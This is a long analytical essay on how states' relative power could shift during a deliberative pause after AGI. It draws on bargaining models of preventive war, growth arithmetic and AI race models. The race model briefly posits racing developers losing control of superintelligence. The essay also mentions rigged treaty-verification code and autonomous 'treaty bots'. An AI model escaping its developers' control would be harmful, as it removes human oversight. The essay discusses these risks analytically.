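# Sources of Uneven Power Growth Among States During a Deliberative Pause After AGI

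## What the pause stops, what it allows, and why relative power still matters

The long reflection is a proposal from moral philosophy that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other disasters it could not recover from, then pause for a long time to work out what kind of future is worth having. It should put off large, irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems, until it has done so. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea, Ord in *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill in interviews from 2018 onward and in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

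Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do almost all human work as well as people or more cheaply. It could quickly make many irreversible projects possible, so people would have to decide whether to wait. A deliberative pause is a period in which states put off such projects while they decide what is worth doing. Ord and MacAskill mostly write as though humanity would pause as one body. If several states instead share the world, as they do now, and sustain the pause through a restraint agreement that specifies what it forbids and allows, some of them may still grow faster than others. Their relative power, meaning one state's capacity to win a conflict or extract concessions compared with another's, would then shift during the pause.

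### What Ord and MacAskill propose

Ord divides humanity's future into three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and fulfilling humanity's potential. Existential security is his term for a condition in which the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes Ord's view that, once the danger has passed, people would be "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us". He wants them to look for a final answer about which future is best. By this he means the true answer if moral questions have one, and otherwise the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If some disagreements persist despite any amount of argument, he would settle for the best compromise among the remaining views. In an endnote he considers deals that divide the galaxies among different worldviews.

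That endnote matters for relations among states. If the pause ends in a division of galaxies, somebody has to negotiate the shares, and a state that grew stronger during the pause will negotiate from a better position.

Proposals for how long the reflection should last span about four orders of magnitude. Ord guesses that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)". The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists other figures: perhaps tens of thousands of years in a 2019 research agenda by Hilary Greaves and colleagues for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thousands or millions of years from the writer Wei Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill in a 2018 interview. In another interview that year, MacAskill pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he thought trivial compared with the billions of years that humanity or its successors might last.

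The pause would stop actions that are hard to reverse. Ord warns against any bold action that could lock in substantial parts of humanity's trajectory, such as genetic changes to human biology. MacAskill's clearest example is interstellar settlement, which he would delay for many centuries. He has also called it reckless to tell very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments and leave the decision to people, at least at first. The pause would still allow much else, including moving between countries and trying out different ways of life. MacAskill favours fairly free migration because migrants' choices give some evidence about which societies are better.

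Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson have objected that existential risk cannot be brought close to zero before the reflection begins. According to an EA Forum summary, doing so would almost certainly take large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and cognitive enhancement, which are the decisions the reflection is meant to inform. A restraint agreement has this problem from the start, because whoever appoints the inspectors and sets the penalties already fixes part of the future. The objection is a good one against a pause that leaves everything open. It has less force against an agreement that forbids a list of projects and permits the rest, though such an agreement gives states more room to grow unevenly in power.

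### Whether the economy may grow

Neither philosopher settles whether economic growth may continue during the reflection. MacAskill comes closest in his book, where he writes that neither faster growth nor higher fertility implies that a society is morally superior. Those claims are about what counts as evidence for better values, so a government could accept both while its economy doubled every decade.

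At least one critic reads the long reflection as a plan for stagnation, while granting that MacAskill does not clearly prohibit growth. This reading is somewhat plausible, because a ban on interstellar settlement would eventually limit the resources any economy can use, and a civilisation that spent centuries treating growth as morally uninformative might come to see it as undesirable. The same critic argues that ending growth would make society close to zero-sum, and that people would shift effort from production to political manoeuvring for a larger share. If that is true of citizens, it is probably true of states too, so a pause without growth would not obviously be calmer than one with it.

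MacAskill's later writing leans toward growth. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as one candidate for viatopia, a halfway stage from which a society can be expected to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. MacAskill's provisional list of what such a society should have includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, technological capability and the ability to avoid war. A society could in principle acquire the first three beforehand and then stop growing, so the list doesn't settle whether growth should continue during the pause. But it does make a general economic freeze seem an odd thing for him to want.

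MacAskill does see the danger in unequal strength. He would want to prevent any one culture from becoming able to conquer the others by economic or military means, and he raises the idea of limiting how populous a country may become. But a rule that allows growth and forbids domination still needs a way to handle growth that leads to domination.

Power could grow unevenly among states during the pause in five ways. Economies may grow at different rates even when nobody is allowed to advance technology further. Digital minds, which run on computers and can multiply by copying, may become more numerous in one country than in another. A state may take control of unowned energy, matter or territory, on Earth or in space. Research that the agreement allows, perhaps in medicine, may turn out to have military uses. Finally, some states may use the same technology better than others, improving through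 practice alone.

### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

None of this would matter much if a state that gained an advantage could bind itself not to use it. The standard account of why it can't comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The paper starts from the observation that war is costly, so some peaceful settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1, state A would beat state B in a war with probability p, and the war would cost them c_A and c_B respectively. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Any split that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B is better than war for both, so two rational governments ought to find one.

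A deal that both sides prefer to fighting can fail because the side that grows stronger cannot bind itself to keep it. This is called a commitment problem. Suppose A expects to be much stronger next year. It would like B to wait now in return for a promise of generous treatment later. But once A is stronger, no court or police force can hold it to the promise, and A will demand whatever its new strength can get. B expects this and may decide to fight while its chances are still decent.

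In Fearon's model, B fears the peace it will have to accept after A has grown, even if it does not expect A to attack. Nobody has to be mistaken or malicious for this to happen, because the governments know each other's strength and motives perfectly. Goodwill and openness therefore do not remove the problem during a deliberative pause. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, could show B exactly how fast A is growing, and therefore exactly how much B stands to lose.

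Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there to avoid a preventive attack, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and Fearon thinks the fear of decline made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't. He does not claim that this fear caused the First World War by itself.

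A short calculation shows how much decline it takes to cause war. It uses the order of bargaining from Fearon and the cost of war from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Two states share a prize that yields a benefit of 1 in every period. War permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the winner keeps the rest. Both states value a benefit next period at δ times the same benefit today, where δ is below 1. The declining state would win a war now with probability p₁, and from next period onward with the lower probability p₂.

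If it fights now, it expects p₁(1−d) in every period, which adds up to p₁(1−d)/(1−δ). If it waits, the most that the rising state can hand over today is the entire benefit, 1. From next period the rising state sets the terms and offers just enough to make fighting pointless, which is p₂(1−d) each period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δp₂(1−d)/(1−δ). The declining state prefers to fight now if the first sum is larger than the second, and rearranging gives

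δ(1−d)(p₁−p₂) > (1−δ)(1−p₁(1−d)).

The left side is what the declining state will lose as it weakens, and the right side is the most the rising state can offer today to make up for it. If the odds are even (p₁ = 0.5), war destroys a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2) and δ = 0.95, the right side is 0.03 and the left side is 0.76 times the fall in the declining state's chance of winning. A fall of about 4 percentage points is therefore enough to make the loss exceed the offer.

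The figure is so low because the rising state makes all the proposals after the shift and keeps everything that peace saves. Powell gives that advantage to the declining state, which then has to concede only what the rising state could win by force and keeps the savings itself. This makes peace far more attractive to the declining state, and with the same numbers the odds would have to fall by 29 points. The table gives the required fall for a few other values, starting from even odds.

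| Share of the prize that war destroys (d) | Discount factor (δ) | Fall needed if the rising state makes the offers | Fall needed if the declining state makes the offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 8.3 points | 33.3 points |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 3.9 points | 28.9 points |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.8 points | 25.8 points |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 7.9 points | no fall is enough |

Patience makes war more likely in both columns, because a patient state gives more weight to what it will lose in later years than to a bribe today. Greater destructiveness makes war less likely. At δ = 0.95, even the model with the lower thresholds predicts no preventive war once fighting would destroy nine-tenths of the prize. If states armed with AGI could only fight by ruining most of what they were fighting over, the commitment problem would be much less severe.

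Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when the amount a rising state could secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the total that peace saves. This is why he emphasizes large, rapid shifts in power. That sounds reassuring for a long pause, since differences in growth usually shift power slowly.

Krainin (2015) challenges this reassurance, arguing that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, though perhaps only after a delay. Extending Powell's comparison from one period to many shows how. However generous the rising state is in the meantime, a century from now it will not accept less than it could then take by force, so the declining state can count only on what is left. If both states barely discount the future, the century's delay hardly reduces the weight of that loss. Assuming even odds and d = 0.2 again, with the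 best possible bargaining terms for the declining state and δ = 0.95 a year, even a steady shift that ends in certain victory for the rising state meets the condition for war only if it finishes within five years. With δ = 0.999, the same shift can take up to 287 years and still meet the condition, as can a fall of 33 points spread over a century.

An annual discount factor of 0.999 would be unusual in ordinary politics, but it is close to what the long reflection requires, because anyone willing to wait thousands of years for a better answer cannot discount the future by much. Governments that sincerely shared this patience would have more reason to fear slow decline than governments that look ahead to the next election, but the short-sighted governments would be less likely to keep the pause.

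Powell describes another cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. A state may have to maintain forces indefinitely to deter an attack on the status quo, and this may cost more than the expected cost of one attempt to eliminate the threat. Over a pause of ten thousand years, the cost of deterrence would keep accumulating.

A rising state can also have an incentive to limit the sources of its new strength, or to hand some of them over, because doing so may keep its rival from attacking. Fearon points to the old European practice of compensation, in which a power that gained territory was expected to let the others make matching gains. But transferring a source of strength can create the same problem again. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because the Finns could not trust him not to use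 the gain to press for more.

In practice, power shifts have only sometimes led to war, according to *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (2011). Declining authoritarian leaders have tended to choose preventive war, while declining democracies have accommodated the challenger, found allies or built up their own strength. The article's strongest claim is that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, but this depends on which wars are counted as preventive. *Putin's Preventive War*, which applies the same logic to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, lists Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as a case. Fearon reads the American-led war for Kuwait in a similar way, as an effort to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over the world's oil. Still, most declines do not end in war, so the condition above is best read as describing when a state is tempted to start one.

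### How small differences in growth add up

Let R be the ratio of state A's output to state B's, and R₀ its value when the pause begins. If the two economies grow at constant rates g_A and g_B, the ratio after t years is

R(t) = R₀ · exp((g_A − g_B)t).

The formula depends only on the difference between the growth rates. Economies growing at 20 and 21 percent a year diverge in relative size as fast as economies growing at 0 and 1 percent. A rule that cuts every growth rate by the same proportion therefore narrows the gap between the rates, while a rule that subtracts the same number of percentage points from each leaves it unchanged.

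| Gap in annual growth | Time for the ratio to double | Ratio multiplies over 300 years by | Ratio multiplies over 10,000 years by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69 years | 20 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.1 point | 693 years | 1.35 | about 22,000 |
| 0.01 point | 6,930 years | 1.03 | 2.7 |

The largest entry should not be read as a forecast, because an economy within one solar system would run out of matter long before it reached that size, and real growth gaps open, close and change sign. The entry at the bottom right is harder to dismiss. Its growth gap of a hundredth of a percentage point a year is smaller than the routine revisions to national growth figures, but over MacAskill's 10,000 years it would leave one of two initially equal states with 2.7 times the output of the other. Over the three centuries that Ord's guess might imply, the same gap would produce a difference of only 3 percent,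 too small to go to war over. States agreeing to a pause of centuries could therefore ignore growth differences that they would have to correct in a pause of ten millennia.

Connecting this arithmetic to the condition for war requires a rule that converts output into chances of victory. As a crude illustration, suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined output. Starting from parity, a one-point growth gap then lowers the slower state's chance by about a quarter of a percentage point each year. At δ = 0.95, that is far less than the 4-point fall within a single year that the first calculation requires. At δ = 0.999, the required fall is less than a tenth of a point a year, which the effect of a one-point gap easily exceeds. On the terms most favourable to peace, the fall of 33 points over a century would require a growth gap of about 1.6 points. Gaps of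 that size have been fairly common between large economies in modern times. Whether they could persist under a restraint agreement depends on what causes them.

The crude rule's weakest assumption is that power follows output. States differ in how much of their output they turn into arms, and rivals who notice a build-up can respond to it. States also differ in competence. Fearon recounts that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces, and it had recently reformed its army in ways most Europeans had not taken seriously. It won the war even though Russia's economy was far larger.

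Military strategy also affects how dangerous a power shift is. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) examines twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. Lee argues that war is likely when the declining state has a manoeuvre strategy, which aims at a quick victory through movement, and that the shift passes peacefully when the declining state has an attrition strategy and can expect only a long fight. Twelve cases are few, and all come from the era of mass armies. But if Lee is even roughly right, the same change in output could be dangerous between one pair of states and harmless between another.

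AGI could strengthen or weaken the link between output and power. Factories that run without workers might switch from civilian goods to weapons much faster than factories did in 1940, which would strengthen it. A small arsenal that can destroy a large rival would weaken it, at least where survival is at stake. Such an arsenal would offer less protection against demands for concessions, because a state that controls most of the world's production can put pressure on its neighbours without attacking them, as the United States feared Iraq would do with oil. The objections matter most when the gap in output is small. A state with nine-tenths of its rival's output can make up the difference with better generals, but a state with a twentieth needs a deterrent that will still work against everything the rival can build.

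## Three views on whether uneven growth can be contained

States would almost certainly keep growing at different rates during a deliberative pause. Realists, who explain states' behavior by power and self-interest in a world with no authority above them, expect the resulting shifts in power to break any agreement among separate states. Some advocates of the long reflection think the agreement could limit whatever lets one state outgrow the rest. Some defenders of liberal institutions would leave growth mostly alone, because they expect trade, imitation and adaptable laws to gradually erase any state's lead. Most of these writers were writing about a somewhat different problem, so their arguments need adjusting to fit a pause among armed states.

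### Why realists expect restraint to fail

The political scientist Robert Gilpin traces the realist argument back to Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin calls the uneven growth of power among states the driving force of international relations. A hegemonic war decides which state will lead the others.

Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), argues that as a state gains power, changing the international order becomes more beneficial and less costly for it. The state therefore expands its territory, political influence or economic reach until the costs of expanding further would exceed the benefits. As P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies* summarises the theory, an order is stable only while no state expects to profit from changing it, and war has historically been the main way to change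 it.

A restraint agreement would be an order of this kind. Its terms would reflect the balance of power on the day states signed it, and a state that had since tripled its relative strength could probably win better ones. That state might still believe in the pause and only want to supply more of the inspectors or receive a larger share of the permitted energy. Gilpin's theory therefore predicts pressure to renegotiate, and the agreement's survival depends on whether states can revise it without fighting.

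Competition could also defeat the purpose of the pause without war. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied isn't an evolutionary future, so states that divided the galaxies by negotiation could still be said to have chosen their future.

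Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought foragers for territory, and the foragers moved, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. Nobody decided that humanity should live this way, or could have organised such a decision at the time.

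Two parts of Assadi's argument raise particular problems for a pause. First, competition can change what competitors value, so even a free decision about the future may reflect values that competition selected. If states compete for thousands of years before the great decision, there is plenty of time for this to happen. Second, Assadi suggests that rapid technological change currently protects uncompetitive practices, because the conditions for success change before selection can eliminate them. An agreement that froze technology to protect deliberation would give selection time to work, and so might strengthen the pressure that deliberation is supposed to escape.

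Assadi sees three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. States might create one voluntarily, perhaps by giving real enforcement powers to bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which today can do little more than withhold help with civilian nuclear power. Or uneven growth might end the competition by letting one state conquer the rest.

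Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent to about 15 percent with the industrial revolution. Assadi imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15 percent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95 percent. A country that kept growing at ordinary modern rates while its rivals stagnated would also get there, without any acceleration. Its output would have to rise about 108-fold relative to the rest of the world's. If it grew 2 percentage points faster per year, that would take about 234 years, well within the "centuries" Ord has in mind.

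AGI might shorten the time it takes for uneven growth to shift the balance of power. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that authoritarian countries could pull ahead by saving and reinvesting more of their output, or by caring less about environmental rules. If even one country waived its permitting rules and grew as fast as it could, it would soon hold most of the world's industry. There might also be no rival states left to restrain by the time the pause begins. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved quickly enough.

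A larger economy does not guarantee that a state can conquer its rivals. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it much more than a twentieth of the South's influence. A reliable missile defence would remove some of the protection those weapons provide. Assadi also warns that a world government could become a tyranny with no outside rivals to expose or defeat it, so anyone who wants the pause to keep humanity's options open has reason to look for another solution.

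Coordination sometimes works without a world government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, then each moved one spot a day so that everybody had a turn at the good ones. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. The rotation reduced inequality by sharing the source of the advantage, without making anyone fish less. The same approach might fail among states, because a state that had first use of a large energy source might become strong enough to keep it, whereas a day at the best spot gave a fisher no such power.

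Assadi relies largely on Fearon to explain the difficulties of coordination, and adds a case in which the settlement shifts power. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they give it 60 percent of the disputed resources. Those resources make it stronger, and it can then demand more. A possible remedy, which Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed for environmental treaties, is for each state to deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it cheats. Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement autonomously.

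A fixed deposit shrinks relative to a growing economy. If a state deposits a tenth of its annual output and then grows at 3 percent a year, a century later the deposit is worth about half a percent of its annual output. The agreement could require larger deposits as economies grow, but a state would have to keep paying them after it had become strong enough to refuse. Treaty bots avoid this problem only if the state cannot overpower or reprogram them. Some writers hope that advanced AI systems will prove they will keep their promises by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because systems like today's neural networks may understand their own workings little better than people understand their own brains.

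Coordination would also become easier if people wanted the same things. Assadi considers whether richer people will fight less over each additional dollar, and whether moral views will converge, either because people come to recognize objective truths or because they reflect carefully on what they already value. The pause is meant to allow convergence through reflection, but that would come late, and the agreement to pause has to survive until then among governments that disagree.

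A strong enough advantage for defence would make coordination unnecessary. Distance protected the foragers of the Andaman Islands from having to compete with farmers until ships could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may isolate groups of galaxies in a similar way. States sharing one planet during a pause have no such distance and would have to rely on deterrence.

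Assadi combines the conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that one is inevitable if all three fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who gives each condition an even chance of holding if the earlier ones fail must accept a probability of at least one in eight. Getting that bound below 1 percent takes about 78 percent confidence in each condition. This calculation is a good way to expose overconfidence, but its result depends heavily on the assumption of inevitability. Assadi also leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad, and the liberal argument relies heavily on the possibility that it wouldn't be.

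Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion from ordinary social change. People in many places make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the results are so broad and deep that they would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve the name "world government". Ord, by contrast, hopes that the bare minimum of binding international constraints will be enough to keep humanity safe.

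Hanson also fears that the pause would never end. People who grew up in a static world of debate might come to think it ideal, and if ending the pause took a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever. Uneven growth makes this worse because it gives a state that gains on its rivals every decade a reason to prolong the pause, whatever it thinks of the philosophy. The states losing ground have a reason to end it early.

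Hanson grants that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, which is roughly what an agreement banning a short list of projects would do. But economic growth is the kind of change Hanson describes, because no government decides that one country will have ten times its neighbour's output in three centuries. A ban on interstellar probes would not prevent that gap.

### Writing limits into the agreement

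MacAskill compares his rule against domination by any one culture to antitrust law, which he describes as stopping any one company from dominating a market. The essay *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that antitrust law doesn't work this way. American and European law allow monopolies but forbid some unfair ways of gaining one and some kinds of conduct afterwards. A company that wins its market with a better product may keep it. Applied to states, the analogy would forbid growth through slavery and allow growth through immigration or large families.

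The correction matters because a state can come to dominate by respectable methods, which an agreement that restricts only methods would allow. A ceiling on strength would meet MacAskill's requirement, but it would penalise success and might restrict some states immediately. According to the same essay, it is not entirely implausible that the United States and its close allies could already conquer the world if they wanted to. In that case, a ceiling would most restrict the countries whose consent the agreement needs most.

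MacAskill has reasons to prefer these difficulties to a world government. He wants more cultural and intellectual diversity, and according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he endorses charter cities, which try out their own laws, as political experiments. Such experiments need societies that can remain different, but a society that fears conquest will copy whatever makes its neighbours strong.

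An agreement could also weaken the link between growth and influence without slowing growth. For a multilateral AGI project, Forethought suggests giving each member country a fixed share of the votes, so that none can seize control by rapidly multiplying its biological or digital citizens. It concedes that the shares could eventually become very disproportionate to the populations. Gilpin would expect a state with a small vote and a large army to want a new order, and fixed votes restrain such a state only as long as it complies with the results.

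These rules won't last if every state does better by breaking them. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a state can sometimes do better by keeping them. They model a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work. Two states each choose to race or to pause, where pausing means taking full precautions. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of it, which would be ruinous for both states. If both pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, and does so safely.

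A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything, and at W = 0 losing is as good as winning. Loss of control costs each state C, which may be larger than 1. Let P be the front-runner's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, let s = 0.85 be the safety level of a race, and let σ measure how uncertain the technology is. When the front-runner pauses, the laggard prefers to pause as well if

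C ≥ [W/(1−s)] × [1 − e^(−(1−s)/σ)] × P − 1.

The front-runner's condition has 1 − P in place of P, so it is easier to meet. A mutual pause is therefore stable when the laggard's condition holds. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. Both states may pause ("Safe Harmony"), both may race ("Preemption"), or the front-runner may pause while the laggard races to catch up ("Subversion"). In the fourth situation ("Trust"), either a mutual pause or a mutual race may be stable, depending on what each state expects of the other.

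The table uses the same formula to give the smallest C at which a mutual pause is stable when one state pulls ahead, with σ = 0.1.

| Front-runner's chance of winning | W = 1 | W = 0.7 | W = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 2.11 | 1.18 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 3.14 | 1.90 | 0.66 |
| 95% | 3.92 | 2.44 | 0.97 |

Suppose both governments think that losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good (C = 2), and that the winner takes everything. Two equal rivals can keep a mutual pause if they trust each other. Once the front-runner's chance of winning passes 58 percent, the laggard prefers to race whatever the front-runner does. The front-runner then races too, until its chance passes about 85 percent, when it would rather pause and let the laggard take the risk. So a fairly small lead is enough to end the mutual pause, even in a model designed to show that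 restraint can be rational.

The table's other columns show that the laggard is more willing to keep the pause when the winner's advantage is smaller. If that advantage is 0.7, the laggard keeps the pause until the front-runner's chance of winning reaches 83 percent. If it is below about 0.58, the laggard keeps the pause however far behind it falls. An agreement might therefore achieve more by reducing what a lead is worth than by trying to prevent one. Forethought's advice to give outside countries large benefits from AGI and credible reassurance about their sovereignty would help do this. The benefits are easier to provide because they can start immediately. The reassurance is harder because it is a promise about what a much stronger state will do later, which is the problem Fearon described.

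C determines how far the result applies to other kinds of growth. The argument suits dangerous research well, because two states that fear the same accident share a reason to avoid it. But a country that reinvests more of its output endangers others only by becoming stronger. Although its rivals may hate this, it has no catastrophe to fear from its own factories, and so no selfish reason to stop building them.

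The model also fits a long pause poorly because each state chooses only once and the contest ends when somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a version with many rounds, pausing would be rational only until additional safety was worth less than getting ahead of the rival. A pause of centuries would probably reach that point. They also expect mutual restraint to be harder with more than two states.

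They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the network of AI safety institutes that followed. These are decent signs that concern has grown, but they give little evidence of whether any government puts C above 1.59, or what it would do if it thought its rival was about to win.

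### Letting leads wear away

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), think many people who worry about the far future are repeating Marx's mistake. Marx saw real trends in early industrial society, including downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and projected them forward into a crisis. The crisis didn't come, because markets and democratic governments responded in ways nobody could have predicted in detail. Goldstein and Salib expect market economies under democratic government to cope with AGI and the settlement of space as well, though perhaps only after radical reforms.

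Goldstein and Salib's argument that leads erode starts with property. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. People who own most of a resource do not own the ideas about how to use it, and if they hold out for a higher price, they give everyone else a reason to invent a substitute. Trade also moves assets towards whoever can do most with them. Goldstein and Salib apply the same reasoning to first claims in space. They add that very unequal partners can still gain from trade, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce.

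Democracy can make promises credible too. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite faces a possible revolution. The elite would promise to share its wealth, but the poor know it will drop the promise once the threat of revolution fades, so they revolt while they can. Giving the poor the vote solves this, because ordinary voters then set the taxes and the elite cannot easily take the vote back.

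This is Fearon's commitment problem inside one country, and liberal institutions have repeatedly solved it by binding people who would otherwise have been strong enough to break their word. States, however, have no common electorate. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future with many levels of federation, in which the rules become weaker as they cover more territory. The rules would then be weakest between the largest powers, where they matter most for the pause.

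They also doubt that any institution will gain uncontested military and economic dominance, because none ever has and because regular elections, separate branches of government and individual rights work against it. But these safeguards mostly protect people from their own government. A country that has them can still overpower its neighbours, and some of the countries that might grow fastest are not democracies.

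Goldstein and Salib object that a long reflection would have to block even modest growth. At 3 percent a year, the world economy would be more than 360 times larger in 200 years, and a society can hardly spend those two centuries preparing for radical change that is already happening. They wonder whether blocking growth would require bans on AI development and space settlement. If the long reflection means continuing to argue about values, liberal societies have done that for centuries and don't need a new institution for it. If an AI system did the reflecting in an hour, people would either have to obey its conclusions, which is illiberal, or be free to ignore them, and then the reflection might not change much. The objection about growth is persuasive against a general freeze, but an agreement that forbids only a few irreversible projects need not stop growth.

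The examples from business may not carry over well to states. The American government was able to break up Standard Oil because it was much stronger than the company, but nobody can break up a great power without a war. A freeze on technology would also forbid much of the invention that produces substitutes. Trade would continue, but it can make both countries richer while making one of them relatively stronger. If it raises one country's output by 30 percent and the other's by 10 percent, the ratio between their outputs shifts by 18 percent.

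Catching up is itself a shift in power. Britain lost its industrial lead as the United States and Germany industrialised, and in 1914 Germany feared Russia, which was still much poorer but gaining. Diffusion, the spread of technology to those who lack it, could therefore provoke an attack that a stable hierarchy would have avoided. But the shift has a limit, because a leader whose rivals merely copy it can expect to end up roughly equal to countries of the same size, which is a much better prospect than indefinite decline.

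Goldstein and Salib would also consider limits on AI reproduction or on the AI share of the vote, because AI voters could outvote human ones. Their models for such reforms include the American Bill of Rights, which puts some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary lawmaking. Whether these reforms are enough for a pause depends on how quickly a lead becomes too large for anyone else to correct.

### The facts that divide them

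Much of the disagreement is about what happens to growth gaps when technology stops advancing. If poorer countries catch up by copying the leader's technology, which is no longer improving, and their growth slows as they get closer, then leads shrink and Goldstein and Salib are mostly right. But with AI workers and robots, growth may depend on how much of its output a country reinvests. The gap between two countries with identical machines but different reinvestment rates could then keep widening for as long as they had energy and materials. Tom Davidson has argued that after AGI one country might outgrow the rest of the world combined. Past economies are a limited guide because people did most of the work, and no country could double its number of skilled adults in a year.

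An agreement that limits the sources of uneven growth also needs inspectors who can detect gains while they are small enough to correct. If inspectors can measure output to within 1 percent, they would notice a one-point gap in growth rates after a year, but a gap of a hundredth of a point only after a century. Some strengths are hard to reveal safely at any size. As Assadi notes, the United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without showing an enemy how to destroy them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might eventually help.

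Inspection equipment can also be rigged. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write harmless-looking programs with hidden malicious behavior, required entrants to subvert a treaty's warhead detector. The winning program looked like ordinary code but could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a state could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

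An effective limit on one source of power may shift competition to another. Suppose a state divides its budget between two sources of power, each with diminishing returns. Its total power is the square root of what it spends on one plus the square root of what it spends on the other. A state with a budget of 2 then has 1.41 times the power of a state with a budget of 1. If an agreement allows each state to spend no more than 0.1 on one source, both put the rest into the other, and the ratio falls only to 1.34. The richer state has cut its spending on the restricted source by nine-tenths but kept most of its lead. The limit would work much better if states had to use the two sources together, as an army needs both weapons and fuel, because a shortage of either would then limit total power.

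## Economic growth when the technological frontier is frozen

The technological frontier is frozen when the restraint agreement forbids anyone to advance it. If every state had to keep using the machines and methods of the year the pause began, economies that depend on human workers would keep roughly the same relative output. But once machines can do the work and also build more machines, a state can pull ahead with the same technology just by reinvesting more.

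### When people still do essential work

Capital means produced things that help to produce other things, such as factories, computers and robots. A state's saving rate is the share of its output that it invests in new capital, and depreciation is the share of existing capital that wears out each year. In the standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, output depends on capital K, the number of workers L and their productivity B:

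Y = K^a (BL)^(1−a).

The exponent a is capital's share of income, about 0.3 in rich countries. With L and B fixed, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, since there are only so many people to operate the machines. Eventually all of a state's investment goes to replacing worn-out equipment, and output per head stops growing. That level is proportional to the saving rate raised to the power a/(1−a), which is about 0.43 when a is 0.3.

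So saving has little effect on output. Doubling the saving rate multiplies output by only about 1.35, and a state would have to save five times as much as its rival to produce twice as much. If one state saves 30 percent and an otherwise identical state saves 25 percent, the first ends up 8 percent richer. With depreciation at 5 percent a year, the ratio of capital to output takes about 20 years to move halfway to its new level. In such a world, freezing technology would come close to freezing relative output per head, though a state whose population grew faster would still gain in total output.

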